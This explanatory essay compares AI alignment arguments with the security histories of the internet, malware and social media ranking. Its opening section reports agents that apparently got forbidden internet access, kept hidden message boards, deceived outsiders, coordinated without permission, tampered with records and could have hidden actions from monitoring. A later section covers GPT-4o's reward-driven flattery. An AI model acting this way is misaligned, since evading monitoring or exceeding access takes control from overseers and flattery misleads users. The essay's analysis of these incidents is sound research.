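Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. One of its teams noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident in early July did not know how significant the messages were. Their repairs happened to wipe the agents' message board, and by 8 July the agents had built another. This is a small example of the pattern MIRI warns about, in which a problem returns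 after a first fix.

A configuration error in September gave another research model limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, had teams of agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses found in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

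People can learn from an accident only if they find out what caused it. The Decoder reports that METR wants an investigation, which could take months, into whether particular training caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address it. METR and Redwood Research's July inquiry was much narrower, and its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes.

The security company Manifold has recorded 59 public incidents in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Manifold found that the median delay before disclosure was 70 days and that only 24% of the incidents had a fully disclosed root cause. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, so it has an interest in making them look serious, but anyone can check the dates.

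In a November investigation, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, a 70-day delay allows as much progress as 133 days once did.

These recoveries are decent evidence that developers can correct mistakes when someone notices the damage and staff can still shut the system down. They cannot refute MIRI's argument, which is about mistakes after which nobody could notice the damage or shut the system down. They are weak evidence against the fear that serious problems will stay hidden until it is too late, because agents deceived outsiders, worked together without permission and tried to tamper with records while people could still contain them. But if MIRI's rough guess about deception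 is correct, about half of the problems have yet to appear. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Facts on which the four positions disagree

Evidence could settle at least part of the disagreement between the four positions, which differ on these points:

- Whether people failed with earlier technologies, as the historical argument assumes, or made many of them safe enough, as the normal-technology view holds.
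- How far a model's design can reduce deliberate misuse. People who regard misuse as a purely human problem expect little from design, while Gabriel and Ghazavi's view leaves room for a model that refuses malicious users because of its own values.
- Whether the values a model learns in training will hold in situations it has never met. MIRI expects them to fail in much more capable systems, and Arvan thinks nobody could know in advance.
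- Whether monitoring and restricted access can contain a system that is more capable than its overseers. Narayanan and Kapoor think so, and MIRI does not.
- Whether people can find and fix faults as quickly as AI improves, which the normal-technology view requires.
- Whether the worst faults will appear while people can still recover from them. Past technologies nearly always allowed this, and MIRI's case depends on AI being an exception.

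## The record of the internet and malware

The internet and malware both appear in the historical argument as technologies that people failed to align, but they are very different. The internet is open infrastructure that carries a hospital's test results and a blackmailer's threats in the same way. Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over other people's computers. In the terms used for AI, its author wants it to have complete intent alignment and no value alignment.

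Malware is therefore evidence of how much harm people do on an open platform and how well defenders respond, not of failed attempts to build something good. It also doesn't always do what its creators intend, since two of the most famous pieces of malware seem to have spread further than their creators wanted.

### Why the early internet left security to the endpoints

The internet's designers deliberately kept the network simple. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) explained why in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. Some functions work completely and correctly only with help from the programs at the two ends of a connection, so building them into the network is often wasted effort.

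"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses sending a file from computer A to computer B as its main example. The network can check each packet of data for errors on the way, but the file can also be corrupted on A's disk, in B's memory or by a software fault at either end. To check the transfer reliably, B reads back its stored copy, calculates a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and sends it to A to compare with the original's checksum. With this check in place, a more reliable network saves some retries but doesn't make the result more correct.

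Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trusted their network, which checked packets as they travelled between machines but not while they sat in a machine's memory. One faulty machine swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million and gradually corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The programmers ended up comparing the files with old printouts by hand.

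Saltzer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to encryption. If the network encrypts messages, users have to trust it with their keys, the messages are unprotected between the network and the receiving program, and the program still has to check who sent them. They still saw a use for encryption inside the network, as an extra barrier against a user or program that deliberately sends out information it shouldn't.

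This argument was about making things work, but it also matters for misuse, because a network that only moves packets can't distinguish a software update from a worm. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI models, which often can't distinguish a fraudulent email from a marketing one.

The designers' priorities support the same conclusion. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, listed seven goals in order of importance. The first was to keep communication going when parts of the network fail, because the American military was paying for the work. The last was accountability, by which he mostly meant tracking who used which resources, not catching wrongdoers. He thought the designers of a commercial network would have swapped these two goals.

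The word "security" isn't on the list. In comments he added in 2013, Clark called this "somewhat odd" and noticed that he had discussed network failures without hinting that someone might cause them on purpose. When he drew up requirements for a future internet in about 2008, he put security first.

The internet's designers were mostly thinking about things other than misuse, so the internet is not an example of designers trying hard to prevent misuse and failing. Its record does support a different worry, that choices which suit a small community of researchers can last long after everyone else has joined.

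### From the Morris worm to NotPetya

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He released it from MIT to hide its origin. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the United States Congress, found that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. GAO reported that the internet then connected just over 60,000 computers, so the worm may have reached about a tenth of them.

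Morris misjudged how often the worm should copy itself. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, but an administrator could have blocked it by making an uninfected machine report "yes". Morris therefore programmed it to copy itself anyway after every seventh "yes", which was so often that machines filled up with copies until they stopped working. When he realised what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

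Experts removed the 1988 internet worm from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and a little over $53,000. GAO warned that a slightly different program could have done far more harm. In *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989), GAO blamed weak security at the sites and the lack of anyone to coordinate a response. By then, the Defense Department's research agency had set up a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, a good example of people learning from an accident that did little damage.

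Despite this lesson, a much worse attack followed in June 2017. Hackers slipped malware called NotPetya into an update for a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread around the world. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) announced charges against six members of Russian military intelligence. No court has tested these allegations at trial. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had infected Russian computers too. If the charges are right, NotPetya was another program that spread beyond its creators' control.

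The shipping company Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers, at a cost of up to $300 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* also lists losses of $300 million at FedEx, about $150 million at the food company Mondelez and $68 million at Nuance, which transcribes medical notes. The drug company Merck lost $300 million in one quarter, expected to lose about as much in the next, and had to borrow vaccines from the American government's emergency stockpile.

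By the end of 2017, companies had reported about $1.2 billion in losses from NotPetya, a total that excludes victims that did not report theirs. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* mentions estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide, which involve a good deal of guesswork.

The harm went beyond financial losses. Heritage Valley, a health system in Pennsylvania with two hospitals, lost its surgery, cardiology and radiology computer systems for about a week. Its administrative systems were down for almost a month.

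Defenders had far better tools in 2017 than in 1988, yet the worst attack of 2017 cost a single victim thousands of times more than the worst attack of 1988. This was in large part because victims had come to depend on their computers. In 1988 a university could keep teaching through two days without its network, but by 2017 Maersk could not run its ports without one.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

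One of the weaknesses Morris used was a memory error. If a program sets aside space for 100 characters and somebody sends it 200, older programming languages such as C don't automatically stop the extra characters from overwriting whatever is next to that space in memory. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can make the computer run the attacker's instructions.

For decades, programmers fixed flaws after attackers found them, added protections that made flaws harder to exploit, and tested programs with random input to find flaws early. These measures helped, but programmers kept writing new memory errors. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by design, because a program that might write outside its allotted memory either fails to compile or stops before it does so.

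According to a post on Google's security blog (2024), the developers of Android, its phone operating system, began moving new work to such languages in about 2019 and left most of the old code alone. Most flaws are in recent code, because people gradually find and fix the older ones. If flaws last λ years on average, the fraction remaining after *t* years is roughly e^(−*t*/λ). Google's simulation used an average of 2.5 years, so half of the original flaws should be gone in about 21 months, and five-year-old code should have e⁻², or about 14%, of them left. If a team stops adding flaws, the total should therefore fall even if the team doesn't rewrite its old code.

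The results fit this prediction well. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, compared with about 70% across the industry. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, so the share did not fall merely because other flaws became more common. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

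Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, against about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, which developers caught before release, so finding one more would double it. People have also had much longer to look for flaws in the older code. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the Rust code has about 500 times fewer vulnerabilities per line.

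These are Google's own figures, but it also publishes Android's vulnerabilities in monthly bulletins, so outsiders can check the general trend. Rust also saved developers work. Rust code spent about 25% less time in review than C++ code, and developers had to reverse medium and large changes about a quarter as often. That probably explains much of the success, since companies are usually willing to adopt a safety measure that saves them work.

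### Encrypted web pages and filtered email

Until the 2010s, most web pages travelled across the network unencrypted. In 2010 a programmer released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that let anyone take over the Facebook accounts of other people on the same Wi-Fi. He wanted to embarrass website owners into using HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, all the time. With HTTPS, the browser checks a certificate showing that it has reached the site named in the address bar, then sets up a secret key with it. People who intercept the traffic can usually still see which site someone is visiting, but they can't read or alter the pages.

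The certificates that websites need for HTTPS once cost money and were awkward to install. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened in 2015, gave them away and automated the work, and browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites. In Google's Chrome browser, HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page loads in 2015 to 95–99% by about 2020. The internet's end-to-end design helped because websites and browsers could add encryption themselves, without waiting for every company that ran part of the network.

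HTTPS greatly reduced eavesdropping, but it doesn't show that the person running a site is honest. A criminal can register an address that looks like a bank's and get a valid certificate for it. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, found that by late 2020 more than 80% of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS. Those sites displayed the same padlock in the address bar that banks had spent years telling customers to look for.

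Email filters have a similar record. Security companies estimated that spam made up nearly nine in ten emails in 2010 and a little under half in 2024, though the estimates come from different companies and may not be strictly comparable. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Most people with a modern email account see very little of the junk sent to them.

Filters work partly because ordinary spam earns so little per message. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich and colleagues took control of part of a network of hijacked computers and watched a campaign for fake pharmaceuticals, in which almost 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases. A filter that stops most copies can make such a campaign unprofitable. Filters are much less useful against a criminal who studies one company and sends its accountant a single plausible message claiming to be from the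 chief executive.

### The fight over encryption

Encryption now protects nearly every web page, but in the early 1990s the United States regulated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export encryption only with keys of 40 bits or fewer, so Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad.

Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The 40-bit export version therefore gave little protection against a determined attacker. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need 2⁸⁸ seconds, about ten billion billion years, to try every 128-bit key.

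The controls also failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, his supporters published the source code as a book because the rules didn't restrict printed text. People overseas could then scan it into a computer.

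Within the United States, the government tried to keep encryption available while ensuring that police could read encrypted communications. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authorisation could combine the halves. The chip sent a block of identifying data with each call so investigators would know which key to request, and the receiving chip would not work unless that block passed a test.

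In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the Clipper chip's strong encryption without giving the government access. The test meant to ensure that access used a 16-bit checksum with only 65,536 possible values, so a user could send random blocks until one passed. On a card with the same system, this took about 42 minutes on average. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

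The US government substantially relaxed its rules on exporting encryption in January 2000, but many programs continued to support the weak keys those rules had required. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers and websites into using this export-grade encryption, which left Americans exposed as well as the foreigners whose security the rules were meant to weaken.

The police were right that criminals would use strong encryption. Ransomware gangs lock files with it, and it can hide evidence from an investigator with a valid warrant. But the controls did little to keep it from criminals, because encryption needs no scarce material that governments could watch and people could easily copy it. The controls also delayed protection for everyone else.

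### Controls on intrusion software

Governments tried export controls again with hacking tools. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries, including the United States and most of Europe, agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods that need export permission, and each country applies the list through its own laws. In December 2013 they added an entry on "intrusion software", after activists found that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it on dissidents.

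The entry defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections, and that either takes or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself, partly so that someone who crossed a border with an infected laptop wouldn't become an arms exporter.

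Security researchers immediately saw a problem with the definition. It described what the code does, and defenders' code does many of the same things as attackers' code. To convince a company that its product has a flaw, a researcher often writes a short program that makes the product run instructions from outside. Sending a foreign company the details of how this works could therefore need a licence.

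When the United States proposed its version in 2015, so many companies and researchers objected that the government went back to renegotiate. That year, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that pays people to find flaws, because it could not be sure of complying with the rules. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

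The controls did give governments some power over sellers. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company, after leaked documents revealed its customers. But Israel, where NSO Group makes the Pegasus spyware, isn't a member of the arrangement, and its regulators approved sales to governments that spied on journalists. In 2021 the United States restricted exports to NSO by name. Blacklisting a company avoids having to define bad code, though the company may reopen under another name.

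NotPetya shows why the definition was so hard to get right. It spread inside companies using two tools that its creators had not invented. The US National Security Agency had built one, EternalBlue, to exploit a flaw in Windows. The agency reportedly kept the flaw secret for more than five years, until somebody stole the tool and published it. The other tool was based on Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, had released Mimikatz in 2011 to prove to Microsoft that Windows stored passwords carelessly.

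Microsoft fixed the EternalBlue flaw three months before NotPetya, but the malware could still steal passwords from one unpatched computer and use them to enter many patched ones. Delpy's publication of Mimikatz helped criminals, but it also pushed Microsoft to improve Windows and let security testers check their own networks. The NSA's secrecy about EternalBlue preserved a useful spying tool but left Windows computers open to anyone else who found the flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor see this history as support for resilience over restriction. It mostly does support that view, although NotPetya's victims might reasonably have wished that both tools had stayed private until more people had installed the patches.

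### Which harms fell and which moved

Losses to online crime have risen despite the technical improvements, which suggests that other factors matter too. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses at $20.877 billion for 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Losses were $17.8 million in 2001, the earliest year in the report. Annual losses have risen almost 400% since 2020, according to CyberScoop.

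The number of complaints grew much more slowly over those five years, from about 792,000 to just over a million. Most of the increase in total losses therefore came from a higher average loss per complaint, which rose from roughly $5,300 to $20,699.

Very little of this money went to malware. The FBI attributes about $17.7 billion, or 85% of the losses, to fraud carried out online. Ransomware, other malware and networks of hijacked computers together account for about $66 million, or 0.3%. (Complaints that mention AI account for about 4%, which overlaps with the other categories.)

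The malware figure is certainly too low. Reported ransomware losses usually leave out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount at all. NotPetya alone cost many times more than $66 million, so a single year's complaints are a poor guide to rare disasters. The figure does not show that malware is nearly solved.

Still, it is clear that most of the losses victims report now come from cryptocurrency investment scams, which took $7.2 billion. A stranger starts a conversation by text or on a dating app, then recommends a trading site that shows large but fake profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Many of the people sending the messages are human trafficking victims whom gangs in Southeast Asia force to work.

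Such a scam can succeed without any technical malfunction. The phone may have no memory errors, the fake site can have a valid certificate, and the payment goes where the victim sends it. The same is true of many scams in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks a business to transfer money. These scams cost about $3 billion across 24,768 complaints, or roughly $123,000 each, which is enough to make writing the emails by hand worthwhile.

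The technical fixes worked best against harms that a computer can detect from activity on the machine or the network. Writing outside a program's allotted memory is a fault whoever wrote the program, and so is letting a stranger read a private message on café Wi-Fi. Fraud is harder to detect this way, because a transfer to a fraudster looks just like a transfer to a builder and is harmful only because the victim believes something false.

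Better software probably pushed some criminals into fraud, since phishing sites clearly adapted to HTTPS. Immobilisers may have pushed some car thieves into relay theft in the same way. But the FBI's totals can't show how much this happened, because other changes could also have raised them. Cryptocurrency made stolen money harder to recover, more people moved their savings online, and more victims may have learned where to complain. If Android had never changed, fraud might have grown as fast, and there would also have been more break-ins.

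The totals also don't show whether the internet became more dangerous to use, because people now do much more on it. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson and colleagues, 2019) found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value over about seven years but had fallen slightly as a proportion of all payments. That is a modest success if the standard is whether harms stayed tolerable given the benefits, though individual victims could still lose their savings.

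## The record of social media

When someone opens Facebook or X, there are usually far more new posts than they could read, and software that has learned from past behaviour ranks them. This makes social media feeds a closer precedent for AI than email or web pages, which the internet carries without selecting among them.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called social media feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". The writer Jasmine Sun, who quotes him on her site jasmi.news, says the failure to design feeds that people are happy with makes her more pessimistic about AI alignment. In a 2025 essay, Altman argued that feeds are very good at predicting what will keep people scrolling, but that they serve people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones.

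### How a feed ranks posts

The simplest feed shows the newest posts first. Most large platforms instead rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the likes, comments, shares and viewing time each post is likely to get. Engagement is a proxy objective because companies can't directly measure whether a post was worth reading.

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions". According to internal documents reported on by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like was worth 1 point and a significant comment was worth 30. A post with 100 likes and 2 significant comments would therefore score 100 + (2 × 30) = 160, and would rank below a post with 20 likes and 10 significant comments, which would score 20 + (10 × 30) = 320.

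Which post scores higher depends on the weight given to comments. If a comment is worth *w* points, the posts score 100 + 2*w* and 20 + 10*w*, so the second scores higher when *w* is above 10. At a weight of 5, the well-liked post would have won by 110 to 70.

The software has to rank a post before the viewer reacts to it, so it scores the post on predicted reactions. If a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of commenting, the post scores 0.2 + (0.001 × 30) = 0.23. A post with only a 5% chance of a like but a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.35 and appears first.

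Facebook had a plausible reason for valuing comments, because talking to friends is probably better for people than silently scrolling. But people also comment when they are furious, and a points system that only counts comments gives an insult as much weight as a message of congratulations. Facebook's own researchers reported in 2019 that European political parties felt the change had pushed them towards attacks, and one Polish party's staff estimated that their posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative.

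### What engagement ranking shows people

People might see angry posts because the platform's ranking promotes them or because they follow angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, separated these explanations with a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

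The ranked tweets expressed moderately more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets normally vary). They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling slightly worse about their opponents, by 0.17.

Readers valued political tweets ranked by engagement less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Across all subjects, however, they slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. Engagement ranking therefore seems to have served readers tolerably well on most topics but badly on politics.

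404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, but the posts that X's ranking favoured tended to conflict with those values. Replies may partly explain this. They made up only 6.8% of interactions but appeared to have a disproportionate influence on the ranking. People often replied to posts they disliked, and X then showed them more such posts. The study was observational, so it cannot establish that replies caused the pattern.

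The best test of engagement ranking's effect on a feed comes from Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users also came to think their network was more hostile to the other party, but their own posting and sharing did not change significantly.

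Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built the engagement feed themselves to imitate a commercial one. Still, studies with different designs on different platforms have found that ranking by engagement shows people more angry political posts than their choice of accounts alone would.

### Whether feeds change political attitudes

It is less clear that seeing these posts changes anyone's politics. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question, which took place during the 2020 American election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. A random group of them got a chronological feed for three months, and the others kept the normal one.

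The people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Despite these changes, the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a related experiment that reduced Facebook users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third but had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes.

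Meta, which owns both platforms, worked on these studies with outside academics. The project's independent observer considered the research rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the studies' independence. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal feed around the election, partly to reduce false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had used the normal feed as their baseline but had not reported these changes.

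Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during the emergency period. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one. Undoing the whole 24% drop would raise the normal feed's share from 59.1% to about 78% of the chronological feed's (59.1 ÷ 0.76), which would shrink the gap to about 22%. This is a rough estimate, because the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment and the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently. The changes make the normal feed look better than it usually was, but they don't obviously explain why polarisation stayed the same.

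An experiment on X suggests another explanation for the lack of political effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the 76% who were already using the ranked feed, those assigned to the chronological feed barely changed their attitudes, just as on Facebook.

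But people who had been using the chronological feed shifted towards conservative positions when they switched the ranking on. They shifted by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. For example, about 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people generally kept following such accounts after the ranking was off. Turning off a ranked feed may therefore not reverse its effects.

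This result rests on the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, and people who avoid X's default feed may be unusual. The shift also may not be due to Elon Musk, who had bought the platform the year before. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that an earlier experiment with about two million users had already found a tilt to the right, but no evidence that the ranking amplified extreme groups.

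Like Guess and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did find an effect. They studied 1,256 users of X for ten days in the summer of 2024, but spent the first three days only measuring people's normal feeds.

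A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for political violence. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as polarising. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants, which reduced their exposure by about 91%, and added more of these posts for others.

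People who saw fewer polarising posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term growth in American partisan hostility, but the plausible range for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it could be close to zero.

These experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all of the most hostile posts, while switching to chronological order changes many things at once, some for the worse. Their experiment also lasted only a week, and nobody knows whether the warmer feelings persisted. There is fairly strong evidence that engagement ranking spreads hostile posts, but only weak and mixed evidence that it has made people more polarised.

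All of these experiments could also miss the harm that the Polish party described. If politicians write nastier posts because the ranking rewards them, people with a chronological feed see those posts too, so comparing the two feeds would not detect the change. Milli and colleagues warn that the long-term effects could be larger than a measurement at one point in time suggests.

### Why this is structural harm

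ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that the platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising, so they profit when people stay longer and see more advertisements. A feed that keeps people scrolling therefore does what the company needs. In the terms used for AI systems, it has fairly good intent alignment with the company but poor value alignment with everyone else. Altman's description is right in the sense of value alignment.

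The first sense is less simple. Facebook said in 2018 that it wanted better conversations, but its ranking promoted quarrels. If better conversations were the company's real aim, the points system was a bad proxy for them. But engineers could change the weights whenever managers allowed it, and the 63 emergency changes show how much Meta could do when it was worried enough. The feed never hid its behaviour or resisted correction, which MIRI fears a more capable system might do.

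This harm can occur without anyone wanting to hurt users, so it is not misuse. Some people do exploit the ranking by posting things to make others angry, but they would get much less attention if the ranking did not reward them. The harm is not simply an accident either, because it required no malfunction; the software correctly predicted what would hold people's attention.

Competition makes the problem hard for one company to fix. In the 2020 experiment, people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, according to Iyer. A manager who made a feed less absorbing could therefore expect to lose some users to rivals, and a new manager would face the same pressure. This fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description of structural harm, but it doesn't excuse a company that hides a danger it knows about.

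### What the 2026 trials established

Courts can change these incentives by making companies pay for the harm they cause. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman known as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury found that both companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew about the danger and failed to warn users (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

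American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, jurors therefore had to disregard the content of the posts and videos that Kaley saw. Her lawyers focused on features such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and notifications. The jury treated the design as the companies' own work, which partly answers Slee's complaint that platforms avoided responsibility by calling everything "content".

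Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her difficulties. YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos. But her lawyers only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. The verdict concerns one person and doesn't establish how social media affects the average teenager.

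The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%. Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that jurors saw internal Meta documents, including one that said the company had to attract users as "tweens" to "win big with teens", although Instagram requires users to be at least 13.

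Meta's share, $4.2 million, is less than it took in every 15 minutes, on average, in 2024, when its revenue was about $164 billion. The bigger threat is the more than 1,500 similar claims Duffy counts, which would total over $9 billion if each ended with the same award. Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what the others are worth, but it does not bind later juries. Both companies said they would appeal. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

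The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection laws and failed to protect children from sexual predators. FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case involved misuse in the ordinary sense, since predators intended the harm and the jury had to decide whether Meta had done enough to prevent it. Kaley's case did not depend on anyone intending harm. The verdicts show that juries will hold a maker responsible for both kinds of harm, at least when they think it knew about the danger.

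### The same mistake in a chatbot

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 had a similar origin to the quarrels on Facebook. OpenAI said that its 25 April update added users' ratings to the reward used in training, and that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

A made-up example shows how such a change can alter which answer training favours. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for a quarter as much as quality, the honest answer has the higher total, 9 to 8.25. If approval counts for half as much, the flattering answer leads by 10.5 to 10, and training pushes the model towards flattery. As with Facebook's comments, a sensible signal became harmful when it was given too much weight.

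OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, and users in a small test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

Sun concludes that this was not a problem "at the model level", because OpenAI could correct it once it decided to. She sees the conflict as one between safety and product goals, and between what people say they want and what they reward with a click. This is mostly right, but the commercial and technical problems overlap. Even a company that wanted honest answers would need a way to measure them, and users' ratings are easy to collect in large numbers.

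Flattery was also much easier to notice than the political effects of social media feeds, which researchers still dispute after experiments with thousands of people. If a chatbot slightly shifted its users' opinions over several months, the effect would be harder to notice than flattery, as it is with feeds.

OpenAI also entered the feed business in September 2025, when it released Sora, an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos. It said at the time that it worried about "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation" (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'*), but it still had reasons to compete for users' attention.

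### Repairs that people have tested

The simplest fix is to change the weights in the ranking formula. In 2017, Facebook gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like, then lowered the weight in stages to zero in 2020. After that, according to leaked documents reported by the Washington Post, people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they used Facebook as much as before.

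X says it has made a similar repair. After the study of replies appeared in August 2026, Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said that X had given predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend. He claimed that this had cut posts designed to provoke anger by roughly a factor of ten, but 404 Media cites no independent test of the claim.

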